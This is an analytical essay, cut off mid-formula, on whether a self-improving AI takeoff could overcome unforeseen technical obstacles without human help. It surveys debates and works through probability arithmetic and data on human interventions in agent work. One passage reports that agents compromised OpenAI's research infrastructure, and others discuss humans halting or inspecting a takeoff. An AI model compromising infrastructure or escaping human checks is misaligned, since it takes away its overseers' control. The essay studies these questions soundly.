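# Whether a self-improving AI could handle unforeseen technical problems without human help

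## What is being judged: an AI that improves itself without human help

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each gain helps to produce the next. Some forecasters expect this process to take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, in a period they call the takeoff. Some expect the takeoff to be short because no people would be involved to slow it down. Others have objected since at least 2011 that unforeseen obstacles would arise, and that people would have to supply what the AI lacked or restart the process. Whether this objection holds depends a good deal on how much the forecaster expects the AI to do alone.

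### Good's argument

The idea of a self-improving AI comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1962) described building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at much greater expense, one with that of a baby, and then one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow.

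The version of this idea that people still quote dates from 1965, when Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, also includes a prediction that the machine would, more probably than not, be built within the twentieth century. It wasn't, but that does not refute the argument, which is about what would follow if one were built.

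Good's definition leaves very little room for human help, because a machine that outdoes every person at every kind of thinking could do any thinking a person could contribute. But Good compared the machine with individual people, and a machine that outthinks each engineer at a chip company might still be unable to do what the company does with its plant and suppliers. A takeoff could also begin before any machine meets the definition, with systems that are better than people at some parts of AI research and worse at others.

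Hall, writing on self-improving AI, pointed out that if people built an AI that was their equal, it could then build another equal, but that this does not mean either the people or the AI could go on improving without limit.

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* is one of several works that discuss the comparison between AI self-improvement and a nuclear chain reaction, which grows as long as each fission sets off more than one further fission on average. It also warns that self-improvement is more complex than that, but the arithmetic of the comparison is still useful. If each round of improvement brings *k* times the gain of the round before, then with *k* = 0.5 all the gains together never exceed twice the first one, however many rounds the AI runs. With *k* = 1.2, the tenth round brings about five times the first gain. An obstacle that holds *k* below 1 therefore stops the explosion, while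 one that lengthens each round from one month to three without changing *k* only slows it. The length of a round is central to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research organisation Forethought.

### From a program that rewrites itself to agents that do research

Good imagined one machine designing another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, wrote of a "seed AI", a system designed from the start to gain intelligence mainly by improving itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, distinguishes an AI that merely improves itself, and so makes steady gains, from one that gets better at improving itself, and so makes larger gains each time. The entry describes neural networks as poor candidates because nobody had designed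 them for self-improvement, though every leading AI system is now a neural network.

The present form is closer to Good's. AI agents write code and run experiments that go into the next model. Agents are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. The next model is a new system, separate from the one that worked on it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term in *When AI builds itself* for an AI that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and acknowledges that no such AI exists yet. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is, and borrows a test from a technical paper, which treats anyone who sets up an improvement loop as claiming that some signal can stand in for human judgement.

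The change from seed AI to research agent helps both sides of the argument. A seed AI would have needed a deep understanding of its own workings. A research agent can do without it, because most progress, according to Anthropic, consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and agents are already good at that. On the other hand, the new loop depends on data centres, chips, electricity and tests of the new model's quality, and each of these can go wrong in ways nobody had thought of.

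The classic disagreement about the speed of a takeoff is between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a sudden, local jump, because a process that feeds on itself "should either flatline or blow up". Hanson expected small improvements to accumulate gradually. Speed is separate from autonomy, since a takeoff could be fast or slow whether or not it needs human work. Willingness is also a separate question. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that AIs would choose to improve themselves, whereas the objection about unforeseen obstacles concerns what they could manage if they tried.

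### Three versions of the objection

An unforeseen obstacle is a technical problem that neither the AI nor its developers had identified before it arose. People who raise such obstacles against an autonomous takeoff may mean any of three things:

a) The supply version: people must supply technologies that the AI lacks and cannot produce alone.

b) The rescue version: people must step in and repair the process when surprises occur.

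c) The many-obstacles version: there are so many unknown obstacles that a fully autonomous takeoff is unlikely.

Suppose an AI that trains its own successors in a data centre has planned every step correctly, but needs a chip that only a new factory with human crews could make. The supply version is then true and the other two are false, since nothing unforeseen has happened. Now suppose the chips are in stock, but one training run fails in a way the AI cannot diagnose, and an engineer traces the fault to a cable. The rescue version is then true, though one surprise is hardly a multitude. Finally, suppose the AI has all the hardware but faces 300 unknown problems. It has a 99% chance of solving each, and people could not solve the ones it fails at. If the chances are independent, the AI solves all 300 about one time in twenty. An autonomous takeoff is then unlikely, even though the AI needs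 no supplies from people and they could not rescue it.

The many-obstacles version, if true, may count against any takeoff, with or without human help. It is also the hardest to check, because by definition nobody has listed the obstacles. The rescue version is much easier to study because researchers can watch what agents do when something breaks.

Early forms of the objection appeared on LessWrong. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2011) collected objections, with a short reply to each. In the entry nearest to the supply version, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore says that human development took more than intellect, since people can also manipulate things with their fingers. Muehlhauser replied only that robotics was making strong progress too, so he more or less granted that the AI would need hands and expected it to get them. In another entry, the computer designer Jeff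 Hawkins says that machines would need training in each domain, which takes time. Muehlhauser answered that a machine spread across the internet could gather experience through billions of sub-agents at once.

Alexander Kruel, a critic who wrote on the same forum, claimed in the comments to have better arguments and linked to them. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (Kruel, 2011) argues that discovery depends heavily on luck, and that an AI without advanced nanotechnology would have to work through existing industry, perhaps by buying shares in chip makers, and rely on people for many tasks. The many-obstacles version comes from Kruel's *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011), which argues that the phrase "explosive recursive self-improvement" hides a long list of requirements that must all hold at once. One commenter replied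 that, without the list, Kruel had left open the possibility that the risk was low but had not argued for it.

The rescue version is less prominent in these posts, perhaps because in 2011 there was no system to rescue. Salvaggio comes close to it in 2026, describing research agents that kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

### How much the AI does alone

"Without human help" can describe three quite different achievements.

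The most modest is task autonomy, where an agent finishes a piece of work that someone has given it. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem, with a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. People would normally have needed two to three days. Claude removed an unforeseen obstacle in AI development, but a person assigned it the job, and this is a single case that the company picked.

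Cycle autonomy is the ability to run a whole round of AI development, from choosing what to try to producing a better model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) follows the research institute Epoch AI in dividing that work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition the intern has task autonomy on long tasks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. Anthropic similarly says that humans still have an advantage in choosing problems, knowing which results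 to trust and recognising a dead end.

A self-sufficient AI would go further than both. It would be connected to machines, factories and energy supplies so that it could maintain and expand itself without human labour. No such AI exists, and Anthropic expects that even full recursive self-improvement would not immediately change industrial production.

Strictly speaking, an autonomous takeoff requires self-sufficiency, because the staff of a power station count as human help. Claude building its own successors requires only cycle autonomy, since people would still make the chips and electricity. An objector thinking of chip factories and a forecaster thinking of research laboratories can therefore both be right.

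### Why people step in

Human intervention means any step in which a person corrects or redirects the AI, supplies something it needs, or makes a decision for it during its work. A count of these steps is easy to misread because people intervene for different reasons. The AI may be stuck, it may have made an error it hasn't detected, or it may be doing fine and people choose to keep a decision for themselves.

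All of these seem to occur in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons behind 500,000 human interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and 500,000 completed turns of work. When the agent stopped itself, 12% of the stops were requests for missing passwords or access, and 11% were requests for approval. Of the human interruptions, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because people wanted to take the next step themselves. The largest group of interruptions, 32%, does not separate supplying technical context that the agent lacked from correcting its mistakes. Even a missing password is ambiguous, since the agent is stuck only because nobody has given it access. These were mostly everyday software jobs, so the proportions may not hold for AI research.

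An undetected error is probably the most serious of the three for an autonomous takeoff. A stuck agent can ask for help or try another route, but one that misses its own mistake carries on and may build the fault into its successor. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* notes that reviews of the obstacles to self-improvement include the accumulation of bugs.

Decisions that people keep for themselves are weak evidence for the objection. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy. This large human intervention reveals little about whether the agents could have continued the research. Such decisions can still slow a takeoff. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

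### Why the question became practical

In 2011 both sides were arguing about machines that did not exist. By June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was writing that each version of Claude could soon build the next one without human involvement, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents already finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), though the company says humans are still central. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

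*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, found that observers interpret the same facts in opposite ways. Some see fully automated AI research on its way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Who is right matters because people can halt the process by withholding their help only if it cannot continue without them. Otherwise, they will need another way to stop it.

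Anyone who wants to judge the objection has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which autonomy does the forecast require: finishing tasks, running the whole development cycle, or sustaining the physical economy as well?
2. Does general problem-solving ability extend to problems that nobody foresaw?
3. How likely is it that at least one unknown obstacle defeats the AI, and how should an estimate allow for obstacles that nobody can list?
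4. What would remove each kind of obstacle: more thought, more computing power, more experiments, or something else?
5. Where the missing thing is physical, could the AI obtain it without human labour, and how long would that take?
6. How often do people step in now, for which of the three reasons, and how fast is that changing?
7. How do agents fare in open-ended research, where nobody gives them a route to the answer or an automatic test of success?
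8. Does the AI notice failures that it did not expect?
9. Would the obstacles that remain stop a takeoff, or only slow it?

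## Whether general problem-solving ability covers problems nobody foresaw

An engineer who rescues a stalled AI project did not foresee the problem either. The engineer finds the faulty cable by ruling things out, trying things and looking things up, and sometimes has to invent something. If an AI can do all of that at least as well, it is hard to see what the engineer adds. Call this the parity argument. It is the main reply in principle to the rescue version of the objection, and it has three premises:

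1. People deal with unforeseen technical problems through general abilities: diagnosis, experiment, search and invention.
2. The AI is at least as good as people at each of these.
3. Whatever is at least as good at each of these abilities will solve every problem that people would have solved.

If all three are true, people on standby add nothing.

The philosopher David Chalmers treated Good's argument in the same way, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny one of its premises. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) concludes that AI far beyond human level will arrive "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to. Chalmers admits that it is not always clear whether a circumstance blocks a capacity or shows that it was never there. Unforeseen obstacles can do either.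 If a training run fails because a spare part is missing, the AI may still have every ability that the argument requires. But premise 2 is false if the run fails because the AI cannot work out what went wrong and an engineer could have.

The word "each" in premise 2 excludes an AI that writes code far better than people do but is worse at recognising a dead end, however high its average score.

Premise 3 also has a gap. Suppose 100 unforeseen problems arise, and the AI can solve 95 of them while people can solve 80. If people can solve four of the five that the AI can't, their help raises the total to 99, which matters a great deal if a single failure can halt the process. People add nothing only if the AI can solve every problem they can, which is a much stronger condition than being better overall. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving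 Software*, notes that mixed teams of people and AI have done very well in chess and theorem proving, and would be surprised if such teams had no advantage in designing AI. The advantage comes from people and AI failing on different problems, so it shrinks as the AI fails less often.

### Improvement before parity

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) dates the explosion from the moment a well-qualified AI starts work at an AI laboratory. Such an AI must understand its own design and compete with the best human minds. An AI that could only help around the house would not qualify, because the speed and depth of human thought would still limit progress. This makes the parity argument true almost by definition, since an AI that falls short of people doesn't count as the start.

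A less capable system could still start improving itself. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, guesses that the minimum is about human level, but adds that nobody can rule out self-improvement below that level. Requiring the AI to understand its own design may also be too strict. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, points out that artificial evolution and machine learning can produce a capable system even if no system fully understands itself. Today's research agents are examples of such systems.

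So there is a period in which an AI contributes to its own improvement and people can still help it when it gets stuck, and the parity argument does not apply to that period. If people stay available throughout, the AI may lose little by depending on them, and the takeoff can become autonomous later. The objection is a problem for forecasts in which the AI proceeds without people as soon as it starts to improve itself, because it then has to acquire its missing abilities before it meets an obstacle that requires them.

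### Luck and the searchlight

Kruel doubts that general ability helps much when a problem requires something truly new. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* compares intelligence to a searchlight for unknown unknowns. Each discovery may make the light stronger, but the next discovery may also lie farther away. An intelligence explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than these distances, and Kruel sees no good reason to assume that it will. Suppose the light initially reaches 1.5 times as far as the nearest discovery, each discovery extends its reach by 20%, and each new discovery lies 30% farther away than the last. The AI then makes six discoveries but cannot reach the seventh. If the two percentages were swapped, it could always reach the next discovery.

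Nobody knows the real percentages. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* likewise argues that the case for an explosion depends on growth assumptions with too little support. But even if Kruel is right about how far away the discoveries are, this does not support the objection that the AI would need humans to rescue it. People who are no better than the AI at finding discoveries could not make one beyond its reach, so the takeoff would stop whether or not they were available to help.

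To show that people are needed, Kruel would have to show that they find new things in some way that an AI can't. Kruel suggests one possible way. Intelligence, on this view, relies on "dumb luck" for genuine novelty, as evolution does, and the noisy, patchwork human brain may be good at discovery because people get distracted and wander away from the evidence. If that were true, it would count against premise 2. One reader replied that there is more innovation where there are more scientists with more time and closer contact, and an AI could have plenty of all these. Another asked why anyone should favour the idea about noise. A computer can also generate randomness easily, and more attempts tend to produce more lucky finds.

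Kruel asked in 2011 why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. Programs have since done so, as a later commenter noted, and AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Those tasks have a reliable test of success, which many unforeseen obstacles lack. Still, it is now hard to argue that machines can't solve a problem simply because it is new.

### Minds that resemble cities

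Robin Hanson thinks nobody could know enough to redesign a whole mind, and that gradual improvement works best. *Is The City-ularity Near?*, a post on Hanson's blog, compares minds to cities. By one estimate, the land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, not counting its buildings, mainly because of how the city is organised. Yet that organisation mostly dates from the time of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works. Someone with a deep theory of cities should therefore be able to lay out a better one on cheap land and make trillions. Nobody expects this to happen, because a city works well only when a great many details are right. Hanson thinks the same is true of minds, whose parts depend on one another in intricate ways. In a later passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson added that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall architecture had made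 only a modest difference to its performance.

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that an AI does not need one breakthrough that improves everything. It could improve itself in thousands of separate ways, and do so quickly because it is fast and can copy itself. I think this answers the claim that interdependence rules out an explosion, but Hanson's main claim was that change would be gradual. An AI that had reached parity could do gradual work without people, so the city analogy is more relevant to how fast a takeoff would be than to whether it would need human help.

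The analogy gives a reason to expect surprises. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and an AI that quickly makes a thousand changes must find out which changes caused problems elsewhere in the system.

Loosemore and Goertzel suggest another way around the complexity of software, which is to run the same software on faster hardware. They would count a thousandfold speedup as an intelligence explosion even if the AI's way of thinking stayed the same. They also expect an AI to cope with complex software better than people do, because it could connect directly to programming and verification tools. But faster hardware may not be enough to overcome unforeseen obstacles, because an AI that would never find the right diagnosis at normal speed may not find it at a thousand times the speed. Someone also has to make the hardware, which brings back the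 supply version of the objection.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published an essay in 2017 called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it point by point the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

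Chollet denies that general intelligence exists, arguing that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. If he is right, people have no general abilities for an AI to match, so premise 1 of the parity argument is false.

Yudkowsky replies that the theorem counts worlds with no order in them equally with worlds like ours, where the past is some guide to the future. The reply uses a coin of unknown bias as an example. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance that the next flip is heads at

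(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Laplace's rule estimates the probability of heads as the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. After four heads and no tails, the estimate is 5/6. A fixed estimate of 0.73 is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias but poor for most others. Laplace's rule is more general because its estimate soon gets close to the bias of any coin. People are more general still, because they can see that HTTHTTHTT is a repeating pattern. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and people have enough of it to walk on the Moon, which is nothing like the places where their brains evolved.

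This disposes of the theorem, but the coin also shows how a general method can have a blind spot. If the pattern HTTHTT repeats forever, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads. More flips or a faster computer won't improve its predictions, though a person would see the pattern in seconds. An AI may have a similar blind spot for some kind of problem that people solve easily. If nobody foresaw that kind of problem, nobody has tested the AI on it. A good record on many varied tasks is evidence that an AI matches people, but it can't establish that the AI would match them on problems unlike any of those tasks.

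Chollet also argues that improving the brain alone can't make a mind much more intelligent, because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. Yudkowsky grants that a mind needs some experience but denies that it must need a lot. If an AI takes three days to learn to use an octopus's body, he asks, "So what?" Chalmers similarly answers another critic that if a body and a culture matter, builders can give the AI both. Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from scratch and surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days of games against itself. But a program can simulate Go perfectly. No such simulator exists for a failing data centre, so an AI learning from one may have to wait for things to happen.

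Chollet also argues that no individual AI will build a better AI, because no individual person can build an AI and it takes a civilisation a long time to do so. Yudkowsky answers that individual systems sometimes do beat the combined efforts of people. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of players who coordinated on an online forum under the lead of four masters, which suggests that human brains combine badly. Yudkowsky replies similarly to Chollet's observation that the cleverest people do not take over the world. He says that people are all very much alike, and that the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build a rocket was no evidence of what humans could do. These replies show that Chollet has not ruled out a machine that outdoes a research field, but they don't show that any particular AI is such a machine. Chess also calls on far fewer kinds of skill than AI development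 does.

Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is his closest to the subject of unforeseen obstacles. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replies that smart agents deliberately work around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy has kept growing. The history of technology supports this reply. However, those agents were people with the whole range of human abilities, so their record is evidence about an AI only if it has already reached human parity. Yudkowsky also accepts that bottlenecks can slow progress, suggesting that if researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast. A bottleneck of that kind slows a takeoff considerably but does not stop it.

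Loosemore and Goertzel reach a similar view about slow experiments. They argue that companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that experiments take too long. It would be an odd coincidence if science had run out of talent just as it hit the physical limit on the speed of experiments, so extra intelligence should find faster ones. An AI might, for example, replace the long wait for a silicon crystal to grow with a clever, tiny-scale test. This argument makes it likely that there is some room for improvement, but we can't tell from today's shortages how much there would be with a thousand times as many researchers.

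The same essay concedes that "the tiniest, least-anticipated factor" may determine the pace. This is nearly the objection about unforeseen obstacles, and I find it hard to reconcile with the essay's conclusion that nobody should seriously doubt an intelligence explosion once a self-understanding AI exists.

### Hall's threshold

Even quite simple computers can be universal, meaning that they can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asks whether learning has a similar threshold at which a program can improve itself without limit. Hall calls this property universality and treats whether people have it as a separate question.

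The evidence against universality came mostly from experience. Chimpanzees learn many things, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closer than others to the open-ended learning that researchers wanted, but then stopped making progress. Theory also gives a reason for doubt, because a system learns quickly by being biased towards certain kinds of answer, and a stronger bias narrows the range of things it can learn.

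On the other side, evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, and by the same reasoning it should have got stuck at single-celled life, but it didn't. Hall finds an argument about science most compelling. An individual scientist has a limited memory, may get set in one way of thinking, and eventually dies, but there seems to be no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn in the long run. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that the community is an example of it, although the average person may fall just short. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, whereas one with an IQ of 140, which Hall takes to be the level of a research scientist, might take off. Hall therefore expects a takeoff to need a whole community of research-level AIs, which would make it slower. Hall also thought that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and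 truck drivers, not programmers, a prediction that has aged badly.

If Hall is right, a community of AIs that truly matched the scientific community could learn to solve any problem, though some would take longer. If there is no threshold of ability above which this is true, or if human science is below it, the AIs may get stuck, but people may be too. An autonomous takeoff would run into trouble if human science is just above the threshold and the AIs are just below it. The AIs would then make excellent progress for a while before stalling on a problem that people could have solved.

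This case is hard to rule out, partly because a million copies of an AI may not amount to a community in Hall's sense. Loosemore and Goertzel treat copying as central to the intelligence explosion, since one AI that masters a field can be copied into any number of experts overnight. But Hall's community succeeds because its members have different biases, so someone like Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift when his field rejected it, can be right when most colleagues are wrong. Copies of one model all start with the same biases. Developers or an AI itself could train a variety of models instead, but I don't know of any good way to tell in advance how much variety would be enough.

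### Problems that are hard for everyone

Some problems may stay hard no matter how intelligent the solver is. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

A commenter on Kruel's post argued that self-improvement is full of such problems. Designing a circuit board involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Managing a computer's memory involves colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. If the best method for a problem with *n* components takes 2ⁿ steps, returns would diminish very fast, because an AI with a thousand times as much computing power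 could handle only about ten more components in the same time.

The same commenter supplied most of the reply. The theory describes how the worst cases behave as problems grow, but the cases that come up in practice may be much easier on average, or have some regularity that a program can exploit. Engineers also seldom need the best possible answer. They make chips with billions of transistors and have never found the optimal layout for one. A better method of approximation could also improve the answers to such problems, a possibility Yampolskiy overlooks when he infers that only more hardware, not higher intelligence, can improve them.

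NP-hard problems are just as hard for people. An engineer helping an AI with one would face the same 2ⁿ steps and work through them more slowly. Computational complexity could limit a takeoff, but it doesn't make human help necessary.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott used complexity theory to challenge one step in Chalmers's argument. Chalmers had reasoned that people would probably create human-level AI by an "extendible method", meaning one they could improve to get a more intelligent system. McDermott's *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012) claims that no such methods exist unless P = NP. McDermott also doubted that any method could be extended without limit, but Chalmers replied that his argument never needed one. He says that a small extension is enough to take AI past human level, and that the resulting systems can invent their own methods.

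The argument then depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. McDermott objected that each gain might be exponentially smaller than the one before, so that the series approaches a limit. This corresponds to *k* below 1 in the comparison with a chain reaction. Chalmers's formal argument excludes this case by stipulating a minimum gain at every step, but he agrees that one can question whether real systems would achieve that minimum. He suspects that the prospects for an explosion depend largely on this issue.

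A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion. A superteacher would be better than every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. It probably wouldn't, because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that pupils' brains have a fixed capacity, while machines can be enlarged. This is plausible, but it does not prove that machines would produce an intelligence explosion.

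Chalmers argues that even without better algorithms, speed and numbers alone might produce something that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. That would be an enormous change, but the blind spots of the original system would remain.

### Errors that build up

Yampolskiy collects many other possible limits on self-improvement, but some of the arguments for them would also rule out things that clearly happen. According to one, no program can ever extend its abilities, because if it can rewrite itself to solve a problem, it could solve that problem all along, and the rewriting was part of the solution. The same reasoning implies that no student has ever learned anything. Another argument is that a program cannot output a program of greater algorithmic complexity (roughly, the length of its shortest description). But an AI that runs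 experiments takes in information from outside, so its successor may contain more information than the AI started with.

One of the more serious items on the list is that a system may be too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works, and as the system grows it may lose whatever self-understanding it had. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle. It is less of a problem for research agents, which work by trial and error.

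It is also unclear how a system could test for intelligence above its own level, or decide whether a change that makes it better at chess but worse at poker is an improvement. People are unlikely to help much with the first problem, since the system being tested would be above their level too.

Yampolskiy's point about accumulating errors suggests a more definite role for people. Bugs that do not affect performance are very hard to detect. They may pass from one generation of the AI to the next and build on one another, much as mutations do, until the system malfunctions or misjudges the quality of its successors. Suppose each generation adds 20 hidden faults, while its tests remove a tenth of the faults already there. The total levels off at about 200, and the AI may still function with that many. If one of those faults damages the tests so that they remove only one fault in a hundred, the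 total climbs towards 2,000 without the tests revealing the increase.

The parity argument partly answers this, since people write faulty software too, and an AI at parity would find at least as many bugs as they do. But that assumes the AI's ability to find bugs is intact, and here that ability is what has been damaged. An outside inspector who is less clever than the AI can still notice what the damaged tests miss, because the inspector does not share the damage. The AI could get some of this benefit without people by keeping a copy of itself from before the fault and having it examine each new generation. However, the copy would understand each generation less well than the one before, and it would still have any faults that arose before it was made.

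## How to put unknown obstacles into a probability estimate

In the many-obstacles version of the objection, an AI that can solve almost any problem may still fail if it meets enough of them. We can test part of this with arithmetic, but nobody has measured how many unforeseen obstacles would arise during a takeoff or how dangerous each would be. Every number in the calculations below is therefore illustrative unless it comes from a named study.

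### Conjunctive or disjunctive?

An event is conjunctive if it requires all of several conditions, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a conjunctive event is at most as likely as its least likely condition, and a disjunctive event is at least as likely as its most likely condition.

In a draft paper, Muehlhauser called the intelligence explosion disjunctive because, like the evolution of eyes, it "can come about through many different paths". Kruel argued against this in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* with an example about a shopper called Mary, who will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine. That sounds likely, but it also requires that Mary has money, that the supermarket is open, and that she is a human and not a dog, which the example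 doesn't state.

One reader replied that the choice was a false dichotomy, since a claim of this kind can be logically rewritten in either form. That is correct, so the label doesn't determine the probability. An autonomous takeoff can conveniently be described as requiring the AI to get past every obstacle, with at least one working route around each. Kruel stressed the "every" and Muehlhauser the "at least one", but the probability depends on the numbers for both the obstacles and the routes.

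### The survival formula

Suppose there are *N* obstacles, each with a chance *p* of defeating the AI, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that the AI gets past them all is

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

With 100 obstacles and a *p* of 1%, this is 37%. With a *p* of 0.1% it is 90%.

When *p* is small, the answer depends almost entirely on *Np*, the expected number of defeats. A thousand obstacles at 0.1% are about as dangerous as a hundred at 1%. So someone who argues from the large number of unknown obstacles also needs a reason to think that *p* isn't tiny.

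The formula also does not show that people would help. Suppose *p* is 1% for the AI alone and 0.5% with engineers on call. Help then raises the chance of getting past 100 obstacles from 37% to 61%, but the takeoff still fails 39% of the time because it meets a problem that neither the AI nor the engineers can solve.

Voting can make *p* very small. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved a 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million steps, without a mistake. Several runs of a language model voted on each step, and it was enough to accept the first answer to get three votes. If a single run goes wrong once in 1,000 steps, it would make about 1,000 errors over a million steps. With voting, if the errors are independent, three wrong votes would come in before three right ones only about once in 100 million steps, so the chance of completing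 a million steps without a mistake is about 99%.

This is good evidence that length alone does not make a chain of steps hopeless. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen obstacles, because every step of the puzzle was the same familiar kind. Voting removes random errors but not errors that all the voters share. A few of MAKER's steps also needed notably more rounds of voting than the rest, which the paper acknowledges could be concerning.

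### If the risk changes along the way

A constant *p* is hard to believe for an AI that is improving itself. If the risk of failure is 10% at every obstacle, the AI has only a 12% chance of getting past 20 of them. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each obstacle, the chance is about 81%, and it stays at about 81% however many more obstacles follow.

However, the risk has to fall fast enough. Suppose the risk at each obstacle is 10% divided by the obstacle's number, so it is 10% at the first, 5% at the second and 3.3% at the third. The AI then gets past 20 obstacles 69% of the time, past 1,000 about 47% of the time and past a million about 24% of the time. The chance keeps shrinking towards zero because these risks add up without limit, whereas risks that start at 10% and halve each time add up to only 20%.

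In Kruel's searchlight argument, each discovery may lie farther away than the last, so the risk of failure may rise with each obstacle. If the risk starts at 1% and grows by a tenth each time, the AI has a 56% chance of getting past 20 obstacles but less than a 1% chance of getting past 40. We could therefore infer little about later obstacles from an excellent early record.

Which of these is realistic depends on whether ability grows faster than difficulty. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a condition for something very similar. Let *a* be the boost that a gain in AI ability gives to later research, χ the fraction of this boost that survives the development process, and σ the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next if

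χ*a* / σ > 1,

and fade if the ratio is below 1. Suppose *a* is 0.6, half of it survives, and σ is 0.2. The ratio is then 1.5. If slow reviews or failed tests cut the surviving fraction to 30%, the ratio falls to 0.9 and the improvements fade, although the AI is just as able as before. In Burtsev's model the ratio can also rise above 1 for a while and drop back when a line of research nears exhaustion. But it describes the pace of progress and not the chance of defeat, and an AI with a ratio below 1 may still get past every obstacle while gaining less and less from each.

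There are some data on how risk changes within a single task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute of work, where a minute means the amount a skilled person would do in that time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a formula that lets the risk rise or fall:

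chance of success = 2^−(*t*/*T*)^κ

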